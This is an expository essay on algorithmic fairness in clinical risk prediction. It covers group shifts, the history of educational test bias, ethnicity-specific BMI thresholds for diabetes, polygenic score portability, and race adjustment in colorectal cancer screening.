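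Although the base rates are equal, the only score that meets every fairness condition here is the useless one that gives everyone 10%. Everyone in group 2 has a 10% risk, so a calibrated score must give all of them 10%, and the cases there average 10%. Balance then requires the cases in group 1 to average 10% too. For any calibrated score, however, the average among cases is

p + Var(R)/p,

where p is the base rate and Var(R) is the variance of the scores in the group. The average therefore rises above the base rate as soon as the scores differ at all. Group 1 can meet the condition only if all its members also get 10%.

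The example also limits Long's argument that Filbert cannot complain of unfairness if his paper would have got the same grade in the other section. A patient in group 2 with the feature would also get the same group-blind score, 20%, if she were in the other group. But this is twice her real risk, because the developer combined her group with one in which the feature carries a different risk.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

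A difference in the mapping still needs an explanation. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) distinguish four simple ways in which groups can differ. In two of them, the features help to cause the outcome, as smoking helps to cause lung cancer. In the other two, the outcome causes the features, as an infection causes a fever. Pfohl and colleagues assume that something unrecorded, such as living conditions, varies between the groups and affects the features or the outcome, rather than treating the group itself as a cause.

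Covariate shift is the only one of the four in which a feature carries the same risk in both groups. The groups differ in how common the features are. For example, if smoking were equally dangerous in two towns but more common in one, lung cancer would be more common in that town too.

Under outcome shift, the features are equally common in both groups but carry different risks. For example, two groups of workers might have the same ages and smoking habits, but one group has also breathed in asbestos that nobody recorded. A 60-year-old smoker in that group would have a higher risk of lung cancer than a 60-year-old smoker in the other.

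Label shift means that the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. An infection might cause a fever in 80% of infected people in every town, but be more widespread in one town. For example, Paulus and Kent's test had the same error rates in both groups, but a positive result meant a 50% risk in one and 63% in the other. So the mapping from features to risk can differ between groups even when the disease behaves the same way in both.

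In presentation shift, by contrast, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different. Inflammation that shows up as redness on light skin can be harder to see on dark skin. Suppose 10% of patients in each group have a skin disease, and doctors see redness in 80% of the light-skinned cases, 40% of the dark-skinned cases and 10% of the healthy patients in both groups. A patient without visible redness then has a 2% risk if her skin is light and a 7% risk if it is dark. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, lists dermatology AI and pulse oximetry among the fields where researchers have documented failures in subgroups.

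For each kind of shift, Pfohl and colleagues worked out which fairness criteria the best possible score always meets. This score gives each patient the exact risk implied by its inputs. The table shows the results for scores with and without the group as an input.

| | Group-blind: calibrated within groups | Group-blind: equal error rates | Group-aware: calibrated within groups | Group-aware: equal error rates |
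|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Presentation shift | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |

"Equal error rates" here means equal at every threshold, which also implies balance for both classes. Combining these shifts, as when a disease is both more common and different in appearance, gives the same results as outcome shift and presentation shift.

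The best group-aware score is always calibrated within groups. The best group-blind score is guaranteed to be calibrated within groups only under covariate shift, which Kleinberg and colleagues assume. Under label shift, it has equal error rates across groups instead. In Paulus and Kent's example, combining the two groups gives a score of 57% for a positive result. That is too high for one group and too low for the other, but the true positive rate is 80% in both. Equal error rates could therefore mean a score is missing information about risk.

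The same counts can fit more than one row of the table, so a developer cannot identify the type of shift from the counts alone. In the example with the uninformative feature, the feature and the disease are each as common in one group as in the other. If the feature is a family history, which exists before the cancer, this is outcome shift, and the developer should look for an unrecorded cause. If the feature is a symptom, this is presentation shift, and the developer should look for a sign that works in both groups.

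Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, training models on 50,000 records for each setting and evaluating them on another 20,000. In their simulation of outcome shift, the feature raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. Adding the group to the inputs generally improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift. Models that included the group were calibrated within groups in every setting, while those that left it out were miscalibrated wherever the mapping from features to risk differed between groups.

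They also used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, whose true causal structure is unknown. Adding race or ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly all groups, but made less difference to predictions of who earned more than $50,000. The mapping from features to outcome can therefore be nearly the same across groups for one outcome but not for another, even in much the same population. The group-blind models were only slightly miscalibrated for either outcome, so a group difference that is detectable in a large dataset may still be too small to matter to a patient.

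A group-blind score can perform well even if the mapping differs, provided the features nearly identify the group. Almost all patients with a given combination of features then belong to one group, so the weighted average is close to that group's own risk. Pfohl and colleagues call this subgroup separability, and it has the same effect as deliberately relabelling the vectors. They cite research in which AI recognised patients' race from medical images. A model that uses such images might effectively be group-aware even if its developer didn't intend it, while a score with five yes-or-no features has much less information about the group.

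Removing this hidden information can make the scores miscalibrated. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports experiments with marginal alignment, which leaves the group out of the inputs and also removes information about it from the model. When the groups had different base rates, their scores became miscalibrated in opposite directions. The calibration slope, one measure of this, should be 1; a slope near 0 means that people with high and low scores have nearly the same risk. In the group with the lower base rate, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06 on one dataset and from 0.98 to 0.51 on another. In the other group, it was between 1.34 and 1.84, so the scores understated the differences in risk between people.

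### The same absolute risk or the same relative risk

"This feature carries the same risk for everyone" can mean two things. Under the shared mapping, patients with the same recorded features have the same absolute risk of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Doctors often mean instead that the relative risk is the same, for example that a feature doubles the risk in both women and men, even if their baseline risks differ.

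Suppose that, among patients without a certain feature, the ten-year risk of a heart attack is 2% in one group and 4% in another. If the feature doubles the risk in both groups, patients with it have a 4% risk in the first group and an 8% risk in the second. The relative risk is the same, but the mapping from the feature to absolute risk differs between the groups. If doctors prescribe a drug when the risk reaches 5%, the feature changes treatment only in the second group.

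Logistic regression makes the distinction easy to see. For a single feature x, which is 1 or 0, the model's sum is

s = c + wx,

where c is the constant and w is the weight of the feature. A shared mapping requires both c and w to be the same in every group. If only c differs, the feature multiplies the odds by the same amount in each group, and adding the group to the model as one more term is enough to correct the risks. If w differs too, the model needs an interaction, which lets the weight of the feature vary between groups. The feature that meant a sixfold risk in group 1 and nothing in group 2 would need an interaction.

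Label shift always produces the simpler pattern. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease given the feature = odds of disease in the group × P(feature | disease) / P(feature | no disease).

If the disease looks the same in both groups, the last fraction is also the same. In Paulus and Kent's example it is 80%/20%, so a positive result multiplies the odds by four. In a group with a base rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to even, a risk of 50%. In a group with a base rate of 30%, they rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, a risk of about 63%.

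Whether a feature has the same effect in two groups also depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. If a feature raises the risk from 2% to 4% in one group and from 4% to 6% in another, it adds two percentage points in both, but it doubles the risk in the first and raises it by half in the second. When the baseline risks differ, a feature that changes the risk cannot have both the same absolute effect and the same relative effect in the two groups. Finding the same odds ratio for men and women therefore does not show that a man and a woman with the same features have the same risk, and it does not justify leaving sex out of a score unless the baseline risks are also equal.

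### The same question in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing asked this question fifty years before the COMPAS dispute. American colleges used the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) to predict how well applicants would do in college, and after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 the test was suspected of discriminating against Black students. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, considered a test biased against a group if its predictions were consistently too low for that group's members, and biased in the group's favour if they were consistently too high. Checking for bias meant fitting one regression line to everyone's scores and grades and seeing whether it also fitted each group. If it does, students with the same score have the same expected grade whatever their group, which is the shared mapping with a test score as the only feature.

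Cleary (1968, *Journal of Educational Measurement*) compared Black and White students at three integrated colleges. At the two in the east, the regression lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the one in the southwest they did, but the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) report in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that larger studies later found the same overprediction. They add that the grades themselves may be biased, perhaps more so than the test.

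Robert Thorndike and others then raised an objection familiar from the COMPAS dispute, that Cleary's definition took no account of the different false positive and false negative rates that arise when groups have different base rates. In 1973, Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity. The choice of definition can reverse which group a test appears to favour. *Predictive validities* (2009) criticises Cleary's definition for leading to the "absurd conclusion" that tests favour minorities if they are biased at all, whereas Cole's definition implies that they are biased against minorities.

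Richard Darlington proved a version of the impossibility theorem in 1971. He expressed the definitions as correlations between group, test score and outcome. Under Cleary's definition, the correlation between group and score must equal the group-outcome correlation divided by the score-outcome correlation. Under a definition closer to equal error rates, it must equal the product of those two correlations. If they are 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation between group and score should be 0.4 under Cleary's definition and 0.1 under the other. The two definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the group is unrelated to the outcome. These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later.

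Testing researchers still use Cleary's approach and separate differences in baseline from differences in slope. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2023) compared three models that predict first-year college grades from high school grades and SAT scores, using data from 176 American colleges and universities. The first model used a single line for everyone, the second gave each group its own baseline, and the third gave each group its own baseline and slope. The third fitted best in all 247 comparisons between Black and White students and all 264 between Latinx and White students. This is strong evidence against a single line, but it does not show that the differences are large. Other researchers reanalysed these data and concluded that the differences were small and were mostly overpredictions of minority students' grades.

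A test that measures ability equally well in two groups does not necessarily predict equally well in both. Researchers used to assume that it would, but later studies showed otherwise, as Olivera Aguilar (2010) notes in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*. Label shift and covariate shift conflict in a similar way. If a disease looks the same in two groups but is more common in one, an imperfect sign of it must carry a different risk in each.

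Measurement error can make the observed slope differ between groups even when the underlying relationship is identical. Aguinis and Culpepper show that the slope for an observed score depends on the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the true slope is 0.5 in both groups, a reliability of 0.9 in one and 0.7 in the other gives observed slopes of 0.45 and 0.35, ignoring omitted variables.

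The same reading can carry different risks in two groups even if it is equally reliable in both, because the groups may have different averages. Suppose usual systolic blood pressure averages 120 in one group and 140 in another, and a single reading has a reliability of 0.8 in both. A patient with a reading of 150 probably has a usual pressure of about 144 in the first group and 148 in the second, because 150 is further above the first group's average and more of that excess is likely to be chance. If stroke risk depends only on usual pressure, and in the same way for everyone, a reading of 150 still means a higher risk in the second group.

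## When does the same risk factor, correctly measured, mean a different risk?

Better measurement would remove some of the differences between groups, but not all. Body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is easy to measure accurately. Yet at the same BMI, type 2 diabetes is far more common in some populations than in others. Diabetes and smoking multiply the risk of heart disease by more in women than in men. Laboratories read the inputs to genetic scores almost without error, but the scores predict disease well in some populations and poorly in others.

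### Body mass index and diabetes

Doctors usually call a BMI of 25 or more overweight and 30 or more obese. The obesity cut-off came from studies of weight and mortality in White Europeans and Americans, according to Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*. They asked at what BMI other ethnic groups in England develop diabetes as often as White people do at 30. They used the medical records of 1,472,819 adults who started without the disease, of whom 97,823 developed it over a median follow-up of six and a half years. They fitted a curve of new cases against BMI, adjusted for age and sex, and found the BMI at which each group reached the rate for White people at 30.

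Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) did much the same in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, using national survey data on 19,335 Americans aged 18 to 70. They counted people who already had diabetes. Their reference was a White 35-year-old with a BMI of 25, the age and BMI at which the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends starting screening.

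| Group | England: same risk as White adults at 30 | England: same risk as White adults at 25 | US: same risk as White adults at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 23.9 | 19.2 | |
| Chinese | 26.9 | 22.2 | |
| Arab | 26.6 | 22.1 | |
| Asian, all together | | | 20 |
| Black | 28.1 | 23.4 | below 18.5 |
| Hispanic | | | 18.5 |

In England, a South Asian adult with a BMI of 23.9, a healthy weight on the standard chart, has the same diabetes risk as a White adult with a BMI of 30, who is classed as obese. For two people 1.70 m tall, that is a difference of 18 kg (69 kg versus 87 kg). In the American data, 1.4% of White 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25 had diabetes, compared with 3.8% of Asian, 3.5% of Black and 3.0% of Hispanic people of the same age and BMI. A score that used only age and BMI would give them all the same risk. If it were fitted to the English records, which are 91% White, it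 would underestimate the risk for most other groups.

The English figures are more precise. The 95% confidence interval for South Asian adults is 23.6 to 24.0, although a much smaller London cohort gave a figure of 25.2. The American ranges run from below 18.5 to 23 or 24. For Black adults, the English and American figures differ by about five BMI points. The English study counted new diagnoses, while the American survey counted existing disease and identified undiagnosed cases with haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that may itself read differently in different groups. The label "Black" also covers different groups of people. In England, Caleyachetty and colleagues found higher risk at a lower BMI among Black Caribbean people and a mixed "other Black" group, but not among people recorded as Black African or Black British.

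Adding each group's baseline to a score might not be enough to correct it. At a BMI of 25, diabetes was slightly less common among Black than among Asian Americans, yet Black Americans had to be thinner than Asian Americans to reach the White rate. Their risk must therefore fall more slowly as BMI falls, so the score needs an interaction between group and BMI. *Evidence of ethnic variations in the relationships between routinely recorded clinical factors*, a systematic review by Orazumbekova, Hamdani and colleagues (2025), also suggests that BMI makes less relative difference in the groups whose risk is higher to begin with. Being overweight or obese multiplied the odds of diabetes by 4.9 in White people, 3.3 in Black people and 3.1 in East Asian people. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimates come from four studies and their confidence intervals overlap.

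### What the guidelines did with this

The World Health Organization proposed a lower body mass index (BMI) cut-off for Asian people, 27.5, after an expert meeting in 2004. The experts used body-fat percentages from China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Thailand, and had little data on diabetes itself and none on South Asians. The current English guideline, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's *Identifying and assessing overweight obesity and central adiposity* (2025), sets overweight at 23 and obesity at 27.5 for people of South Asian, Chinese, other Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African or African-Caribbean background.

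Using one lower cut-off for so many populations repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. Going by the English diabetes data, 27.5 is close to right for Chinese and Arab adults, slightly low for Black adults taken together, and 3.6 points too high for South Asians. The right cut-off for heart disease or early death could be different, as Caleyachetty and colleagues acknowledge.

The US Preventive Services Task Force and the American Diabetes Association recommend screening Asian Americans for diabetes from a BMI of 23, but neither sets a lower threshold for Black or Hispanic adults. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening Criteria* tested the Task Force's earlier criteria on patients of community health centres. Among patients who developed prediabetes or diabetes, the criteria identified 54.5% of White patients, 50.3% of Black patients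 and 37.7% of Hispanic patients. The criteria relied on age and weight, so they missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients, who more often developed the condition at a normal weight or before the age of 40.

A rule can avoid the problem by relying less on BMI. The American Diabetes Association now recommends testing everyone from the age of 35, regardless of weight, and younger adults who are overweight and have another risk factor. *Clinical performance and health equity implications* (2023) found that these criteria catch 95% of cases, with no overall difference by race or ethnicity but some difference among men. However, 83% of American adults without diagnosed diabetes qualify for a test, including nearly three-quarters of those who have neither diabetes nor prediabetes. That may be acceptable for a cheap blood test, but it would not be for a drug or a biopsy.

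### "Asian" is several populations

The American studies mostly treat Asian people as one group. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* (Vicks, Lo and colleagues, 2022) had enough records to separate them into subgroups, with 373,098 patients aged 45 to 64 from one health plan in northern California. It used the standard weight categories for White patients and the lower Asian cut-offs for everyone else. If those cut-offs worked, the figures in each row of this table would be roughly equal.

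| Women with diabetes | White | Chinese | Filipina | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy weight | 2% | 6% | 13% | 14% |
| Overweight | 6% | 10% | 21% | 18% |
| Obese | 17% | 24% | 36% | 29% |

Men showed the same pattern. At a healthy weight, 5% of White men and 10% of Chinese men had diabetes, compared with 25% to 28% of Filipino and South Asian men. But prediabetes was about equally common in the three Asian groups. Filipino and South Asian people seem to progress from prediabetes to diabetes more often than Chinese people, or sooner, and Vicks and colleagues could not tell why.

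Pooling the three groups of healthy-weight women gives a figure of about 9%, which is too high for Chinese women and too low for the other two groups. The pooled figure would be higher in a health plan with more Filipina members.

A doctor who knows that a patient is South Asian, but has only a published figure for Asian women, can infer little about that patient's risk. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, analyse this mismatch between research and clinical categories and find that the range of possible risks can be wide. If a subgroup makes up a share q of a group with overall risk p, its risk can be as high as p/q, which would happen if every case were in that subgroup. In the Californian example, Chinese women were about 60% of the healthy-weight Asian women, so a pooled risk of 9% means that theirs could be anywhere from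 0 to 15%. South Asian women were about 10%, so their risk could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out takes outside knowledge or separate data, which the smallest groups need most because their ranges are widest.

Rates of cardiovascular disease also differ among Asian groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 542,848 patients in southern California for up to ten years. After adjustment for age and sex, Filipino patients had 4.1 cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years, while Korean and Chinese patients had about 2.6. The order of the groups changed with the outcome. South Asian patients had more than twice the heart attack rate of Chinese patients but a slightly lower rate of stroke caused by a blocked artery. Some of this variation reflects features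 that the PREVENT equations take into account, such as diabetes, which 17% of Filipino patients and 9% of Chinese patients had. The equations were well calibrated for Asian patients as a whole, but their performance varied between the separate groups.

*Distinct metabolic syndrome profiles across Asian American subpopulations* reports similar differences in metabolic syndrome, a cluster of warning signs such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar. Among women with a BMI below 23, the syndrome was more common in Filipina Americans than in Chinese Americans.

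### What ethnicity stands in for

A recorded ethnic category does not itself cause diabetes, so something associated with ethnicity must account for these gaps. The leading candidate is where the body stores fat. BMI counts all weight alike, but fat around the organs (visceral fat) disturbs the body's response to insulin more than fat under the skin. Some people build up visceral fat while still slim.

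The best evidence for this concerns East Asians. Smith, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-ancestry Polygenic Mechanisms of Type 2 Diabetes Elucidate Disease Processes*, sorted 650 genetic variants linked to diabetes into twelve clusters according to the other traits they affect. Two clusters were associated with a lower BMI but a higher risk of diabetes, as one would expect of variants that cause the body to store fat in harmful places. For one of these clusters, 89% of people with East Asian ancestry had a genetic score above a level that 10% of people with European ancestry exceeded. The researchers then used two American biobanks, with over 100,000 participants, to find the BMI at which each ancestry group had the same diabetes risk as Europeans with a BMI of 30. They repeated the calculation after adjusting for the genetic scores for the two clusters.

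| Genetic ancestry | BMI with the same risk as Europeans at 30 | After adjusting for the two scores | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 24.2 | 28.5 | about 75% |
| Admixed American | 23.7 | 25.0 | about 20% |
| South Asian | 20.8 | 22.0 | about 13% |
| African | 25.2 | 25.1 | none |

For East Asians, much of what the label contributes to a diabetes score seems to be information about inherited fat distribution. There is also some evidence that fat distribution is the intermediate step between genes and diabetes. Among about 9,000 participants whose fat was measured, the link between one of the two scores and diabetes fell by almost half when Smith and colleagues accounted for the ratio of visceral fat to fat under the skin. The estimate that genes explain 75% of the gap is imprecise. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 27.1 to 30.0, so genes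 could explain anywhere from half of the gap to all of it.

The South Asian gap is larger and harder to explain. *Genetic basis of early onset and progression of type 2 diabetes* studied British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, 11,678 of whom had type 2 diabetes. Those with a high genetic risk of both poor fat distribution and insulin deficiency were 8.2 years younger at diagnosis and had a BMI three points lower than those with a low genetic risk of both. In another British dataset, South Asians carried more of both kinds of risk than White Europeans. So genes matter here too, including among people with the same ethnic label. But in the American data, adjusting for the fat-distribution scores left eight of the nine BMI points unexplained. *Ethnic diversity in precision medicine* (Misra, 2025) reviews other possible causes: weaker insulin-producing cells, less muscle to take up sugar from the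 blood, and poor nutrition in the womb followed by plentiful food throughout life. Each has some supporting evidence, but nobody has yet shown how much of the gap it explains.

Moving to a richer country cannot fully explain the difference. Misra cites a comparison in which 23.5% of normal-weight men in the Indian city of Chennai had diabetes, against 6.1% of normal-weight White American men. Poverty does not seem to be the main explanation in England either, because the cut-offs hardly changed when Caleyachetty and colleagues adjusted for smoking and deprivation. But this is a weak test, because they measured deprivation by the location of the doctor's practice, which is a poor measure of a patient's diet and does not capture her childhood at all. The cause is still unresolved for Black adults in both countries.

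If ethnicity stands in for fat distribution, measuring that distribution more directly might make the label unnecessary, as recording the number of cigarettes did in the smoking example. Alongside its two BMI scales, NICE already uses a single scale for waist-to-height ratio, with increased risk from 0.5, for both sexes and every ethnicity. The meta-analysis by Orazumbekova and colleagues gives some support for preferring waist measurements. In it, a higher waist-to-hip ratio, a related measure, multiplied the odds of diabetes by 2.5 in White people and 2.7 in Black people, a much smaller difference than for BMI. But this result comes from only two studies, and a shared cut-off requires equal absolute risks, which equal odds ratios do not guarantee.

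In *Genetic variants explain ancestry‐related differences in type 2 diabetes risk*, Deutsch, Smith and Udler (2024) propose giving each person their own BMI threshold, calculated from age, sex and the genes for fat distribution. Above these thresholds, people of European and East Asian ancestry had about the same risk of diabetes. The method would also work for someone with one Chinese and one White parent, for whom current guidelines give no clear threshold. It did little to equalize risk for people of African or South Asian ancestry, perhaps because genetic studies have included too few of them to find the relevant variants.

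### Why a genetic score travels badly

A polygenic score adds up many small inherited effects. For each variant j, the developer counts how many copies of the risk version a person has (0, 1 or 2), multiplies the count g by a weight w, and sums the results:

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

The weights come from genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease at millions of places in the genome. Most participants have had European ancestry.

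Such studies usually find a marker close to the causal variant rather than the variant itself. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, but which ones are depends on a population's history. Suppose a causal variant raises the risk of a disease from 5% to 10% in everybody. In the population where researchers trained the score, 90% of people with the marker also have the causal variant, compared with 10% of people without the marker. Their risks are 9.5% and 5.5%, a difference of 4 percentage points. In a second population the shares are 60% and 40%, so the risks are 8% and 7%, a difference of only 1 point. The marker is much less useful for predicting risk in the second population, even though the laboratory has read it correctly in both and the causal variant has the same effect.

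Variants that are rare in the training population also reduce accuracy, because a study may miss them even if they are common and important elsewhere. Environment can also change what a variant does. A gene that promotes weight gain, for instance, may matter little where food is scarce. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* (Cromer, Cobran and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score can become less accurate as patients differ socially, as well as genetically, from the people it was developed on.

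Privé and colleagues (2022) measured the loss of predictive power in *Portability of 245 polygenic scores*. They trained scores on people of north-western European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and tested them on other participants in that cohort, which kept differences in country and data collection small. The scores kept about 65% of the predictive power they had in British people of European ancestry when tested in people of Indian ancestry, 49% in people of Chinese ancestry and 18% in people of Nigerian ancestry. The decline follows genetic distance so regularly that the genetic explanations must account for much of it.

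Polygenic scores also lose accuracy within a single continental ancestry group. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, measured each person's genetic distance from the training sample. Among patients of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. Scores were about as accurate for the nearest tenth of Hispanic patients as for the most distant tenth of European-ancestry patients. An ancestry label only roughly approximates this distance, and a developer who has the genetic data can use the distance itself.

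It is harder to establish whether some variants really do more harm in one population than in another. *Heterogeneity in the development of diabetes-related complications* describes a study of over 2.5 million people in which variants affecting the insulin-producing cells had stronger effects in East Asians, while those affecting obesity and fat distribution had stronger effects in Europeans. Diet or other genes could explain these differences, but so could markers that track their causal variants more closely in one group than in the other, as in the example above.

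### Diabetes, smoking and the hearts of women and men

Men and women with the same BMI also have different rates of diabetes. In the Californian data, 5% of White men and 2% of White women at a healthy weight had diabetes, and among obese patients the figures were 23% and 17%. The official weight categories are the same for both sexes.

Diabetes multiplies a woman's risk of coronary heart disease by more than it multiplies a man's. In *Diabetes as risk factor for incident coronary heart disease in women compared with men*, Peters, Huxley and Woodward (2014) combined 64 cohorts with 858,507 participants and found that diabetes multiplied the risk by 2.82 in women and 2.16 in men. When they compared the sexes within each cohort and adjusted for other risk factors, the relative risk was 44% higher in women. In *Cigarette smoking as a risk factor for coronary heart disease in women compared with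 men*, Huxley and Woodward (2011) found that the relative risk from smoking was 25% higher in women, across 75 cohorts with 2.4 million participants.

Although diabetes raised the risk of coronary disease by a larger multiple in women, a woman with diabetes can still have a lower risk than a man with diabetes, because the disease is less common in women to begin with. The table applies the two relative risks for diabetes to invented but plausible ten-year risks.

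| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without diabetes | 2% | 5% |
| Relative risk from diabetes | 2.82 | 2.16 |
| Risk with diabetes | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| Extra cases per 1,000 people with diabetes | 36 | 58 |
| Estimate using a relative risk of 2.5 for both | 5.0% | 12.5% |

The woman has the larger relative risk, but the man has the higher risk and the larger absolute increase. The last row shows what would happen if an equation gave each sex its own baseline but the same weight for diabetes. It would underestimate the risk of women with diabetes and overestimate that of men with diabetes, even though both baselines were correct.

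Women's lower baseline risk may explain part of the difference in relative risk, since the same absolute increase is a larger multiple of a smaller risk. Physiology probably contributes too. Women tend to gain more weight than men before they develop diabetes, and one common explanation is that their blood pressure and cholesterol have therefore had longer to deteriorate by the time of diagnosis. The Californian figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Peters and colleagues thought that differences in drug treatment were unlikely to explain women's excess risk from diabetes. Smith and colleagues found that one of their fat-distribution scores raised the waist-to-hip ratio four times as much in women as in men, and they suspect that sex hormones are responsible. Here sex looks more like part of the mechanism than ethnicity does, since the same genetic variants act differently in women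 and men.

The cause is less clear for smoking. Huxley and Woodward could not tell whether women's bodies react more strongly to smoke or whether women smoke differently, for example by inhaling more from each cigarette. They found no difference between the sexes among people who had quit smoking.

Developers of cardiovascular scores usually handle these differences by fitting one equation for women and another for men, as the PREVENT team did. This amounts to including an interaction between sex and every feature, so nobody has to decide in advance which weights differ. It also splits the data in two, but PREVENT had over three million people and roughly equal numbers of each sex, so each equation still had enough data. The same approach would be much harder for the Asian groups that Au and colleagues compared. Asian and Pacific Islander participants together made up less than 3% of the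 people used to develop PREVENT, or fewer than 100,000. If they were divided by ethnicity and then by sex, some groups would have too few heart attacks to estimate a dozen separate weights reliably.

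## When does the same recorded value hide a different state of health?

A nurse can weigh almost any patient accurately, but some features are harder to record accurately for some patients than for others. A family history depends on what a patient knows about her relatives, and an oxygen reading depends on how light passes through her skin. A feature recorded with more errors in one group can carry a different risk in that group, even when the disease behaves identically in both groups, as with the unreliable test scores that Aguinis and Culpepper analysed.

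### What errors do to a feature

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have a certain feature. In both groups, 20% of patients with the feature and 5% of those without it develop a disease. Doctors record the feature correctly in group 1, but in group 2 they miss it in half of the patients who have it. The table shows how many patients develop the disease. Its last column shows the numbers for group 2 if doctors also recorded the feature for 200 patients who do not have it.

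| | Group 1: accurate record | Group 2: half the entries missing | Group 2: half missing and 200 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on record | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) |
| Feature not on record | 30 of 600 (5%) | 70 of 800 (8.8%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

Missing entries do not change the average risk of patients who have the feature on record, which is still 20%. But of the 800 patients in group 2 with nothing on record, 200 have the feature, so the average risk without an entry is 8.8% instead of 5%. The recorded feature is also a weaker predictor in group 2, where patients with it on record have 2.3 times the risk of the others, compared with four times in group 1. False entries lower the average risk of patients with the feature on record, and the two kinds of error together make the recorded feature almost useless for predicting risk.

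A group-blind score fitted to group 1, whose records are accurate, and group 2, whose records have missing entries, would give 20% to patients with the feature on record and 7.1% to the rest. The 7.1% is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2. A group-aware score would correct this for each group as a whole, but it would still give 8.8% to the 200 patients whose feature the doctors overlooked, although their risk is 20%.

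At a threshold of 15%, either score flags 73% of the cases in group 1 and 36% in group 2. The patients' real risks are the same in both groups, and the gap comes entirely from bad records. In Hedden's example of coins in two rooms, by contrast, a gap in error rates arose without any mistake. Adding the group to the score makes it calibrated but leaves the gap, which only better records can close.

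Missing entries matter less when the feature is rare. If only 40 of the 1,000 patients had it and doctors missed it in half of them, the risk among patients with no record of the feature would rise from 5% to 5.3%.

### Family history of colorectal cancer

People whose parent, brother or sister has had colorectal cancer get it more often, so doctors ask about family history. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) suspected that a blank family history means less in Black patients, because the doctor may not have asked or the patient may not know. They used data from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, recruited mainly at community health centres in the south-eastern United States. Of these, 69.1% were Black and 30.9% White, and 1.4% developed colorectal cancer within ten years.

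Black participants reported an affected relative less often than White participants (5.9% versus 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer themselves. They were also more likely not to know whether a relative had been affected (7.2% versus 4.4%), and the main analysis counted "don't know" as no family history.

After adjustment for age, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 in White participants (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). In Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so a reported family history had no clear association with their risk.

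Zink and colleagues then built two scores from the features in an existing American screening tool, such as age, sex, smoking and past colonoscopies. One was group-blind, and the other added race and an interaction between race and family history. The interaction was 0.56, which reduces the odds ratio for family history from 1.80 in White participants to 1.02 in Black participants. The table gives the odds that each score assigns to otherwise similar people, relative to a White person with no reported family history.

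| | Group-blind score | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| White, no family history reported | 1 | 1 |
| White, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no family history reported | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The group-blind score underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The group-aware score was better calibrated for both groups but ranked people hardly any better. The AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random case above a random non-case, rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants.

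We should expect only a tiny change in the AUC, because multiplying the odds of everyone in a group by the same number does not change their order within that group, and only 6.7% of participants reported a family history. A developer who looked only at the AUC would conclude that race made no difference and miss the improvement in calibration.

The two scores would still select different people for screening. Black participants made up 66.1% of the highest-scoring half under the group-blind score and 74.4% under the group-aware one. Leaving race out would therefore have moved some Black patients into a lower risk category and deprived them of care, which is the harm that critics of race in clinical scores have worried including it would cause.

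Most of this rise must come from the higher baseline for Black participants, because the interaction changes scores only for the 5.9% who reported an affected relative, and it lowers them. Zink and colleagues think the higher baseline has several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. The rise to 74.4% is therefore good evidence that this score needed to include race, but weak evidence that poor family history data were the reason.

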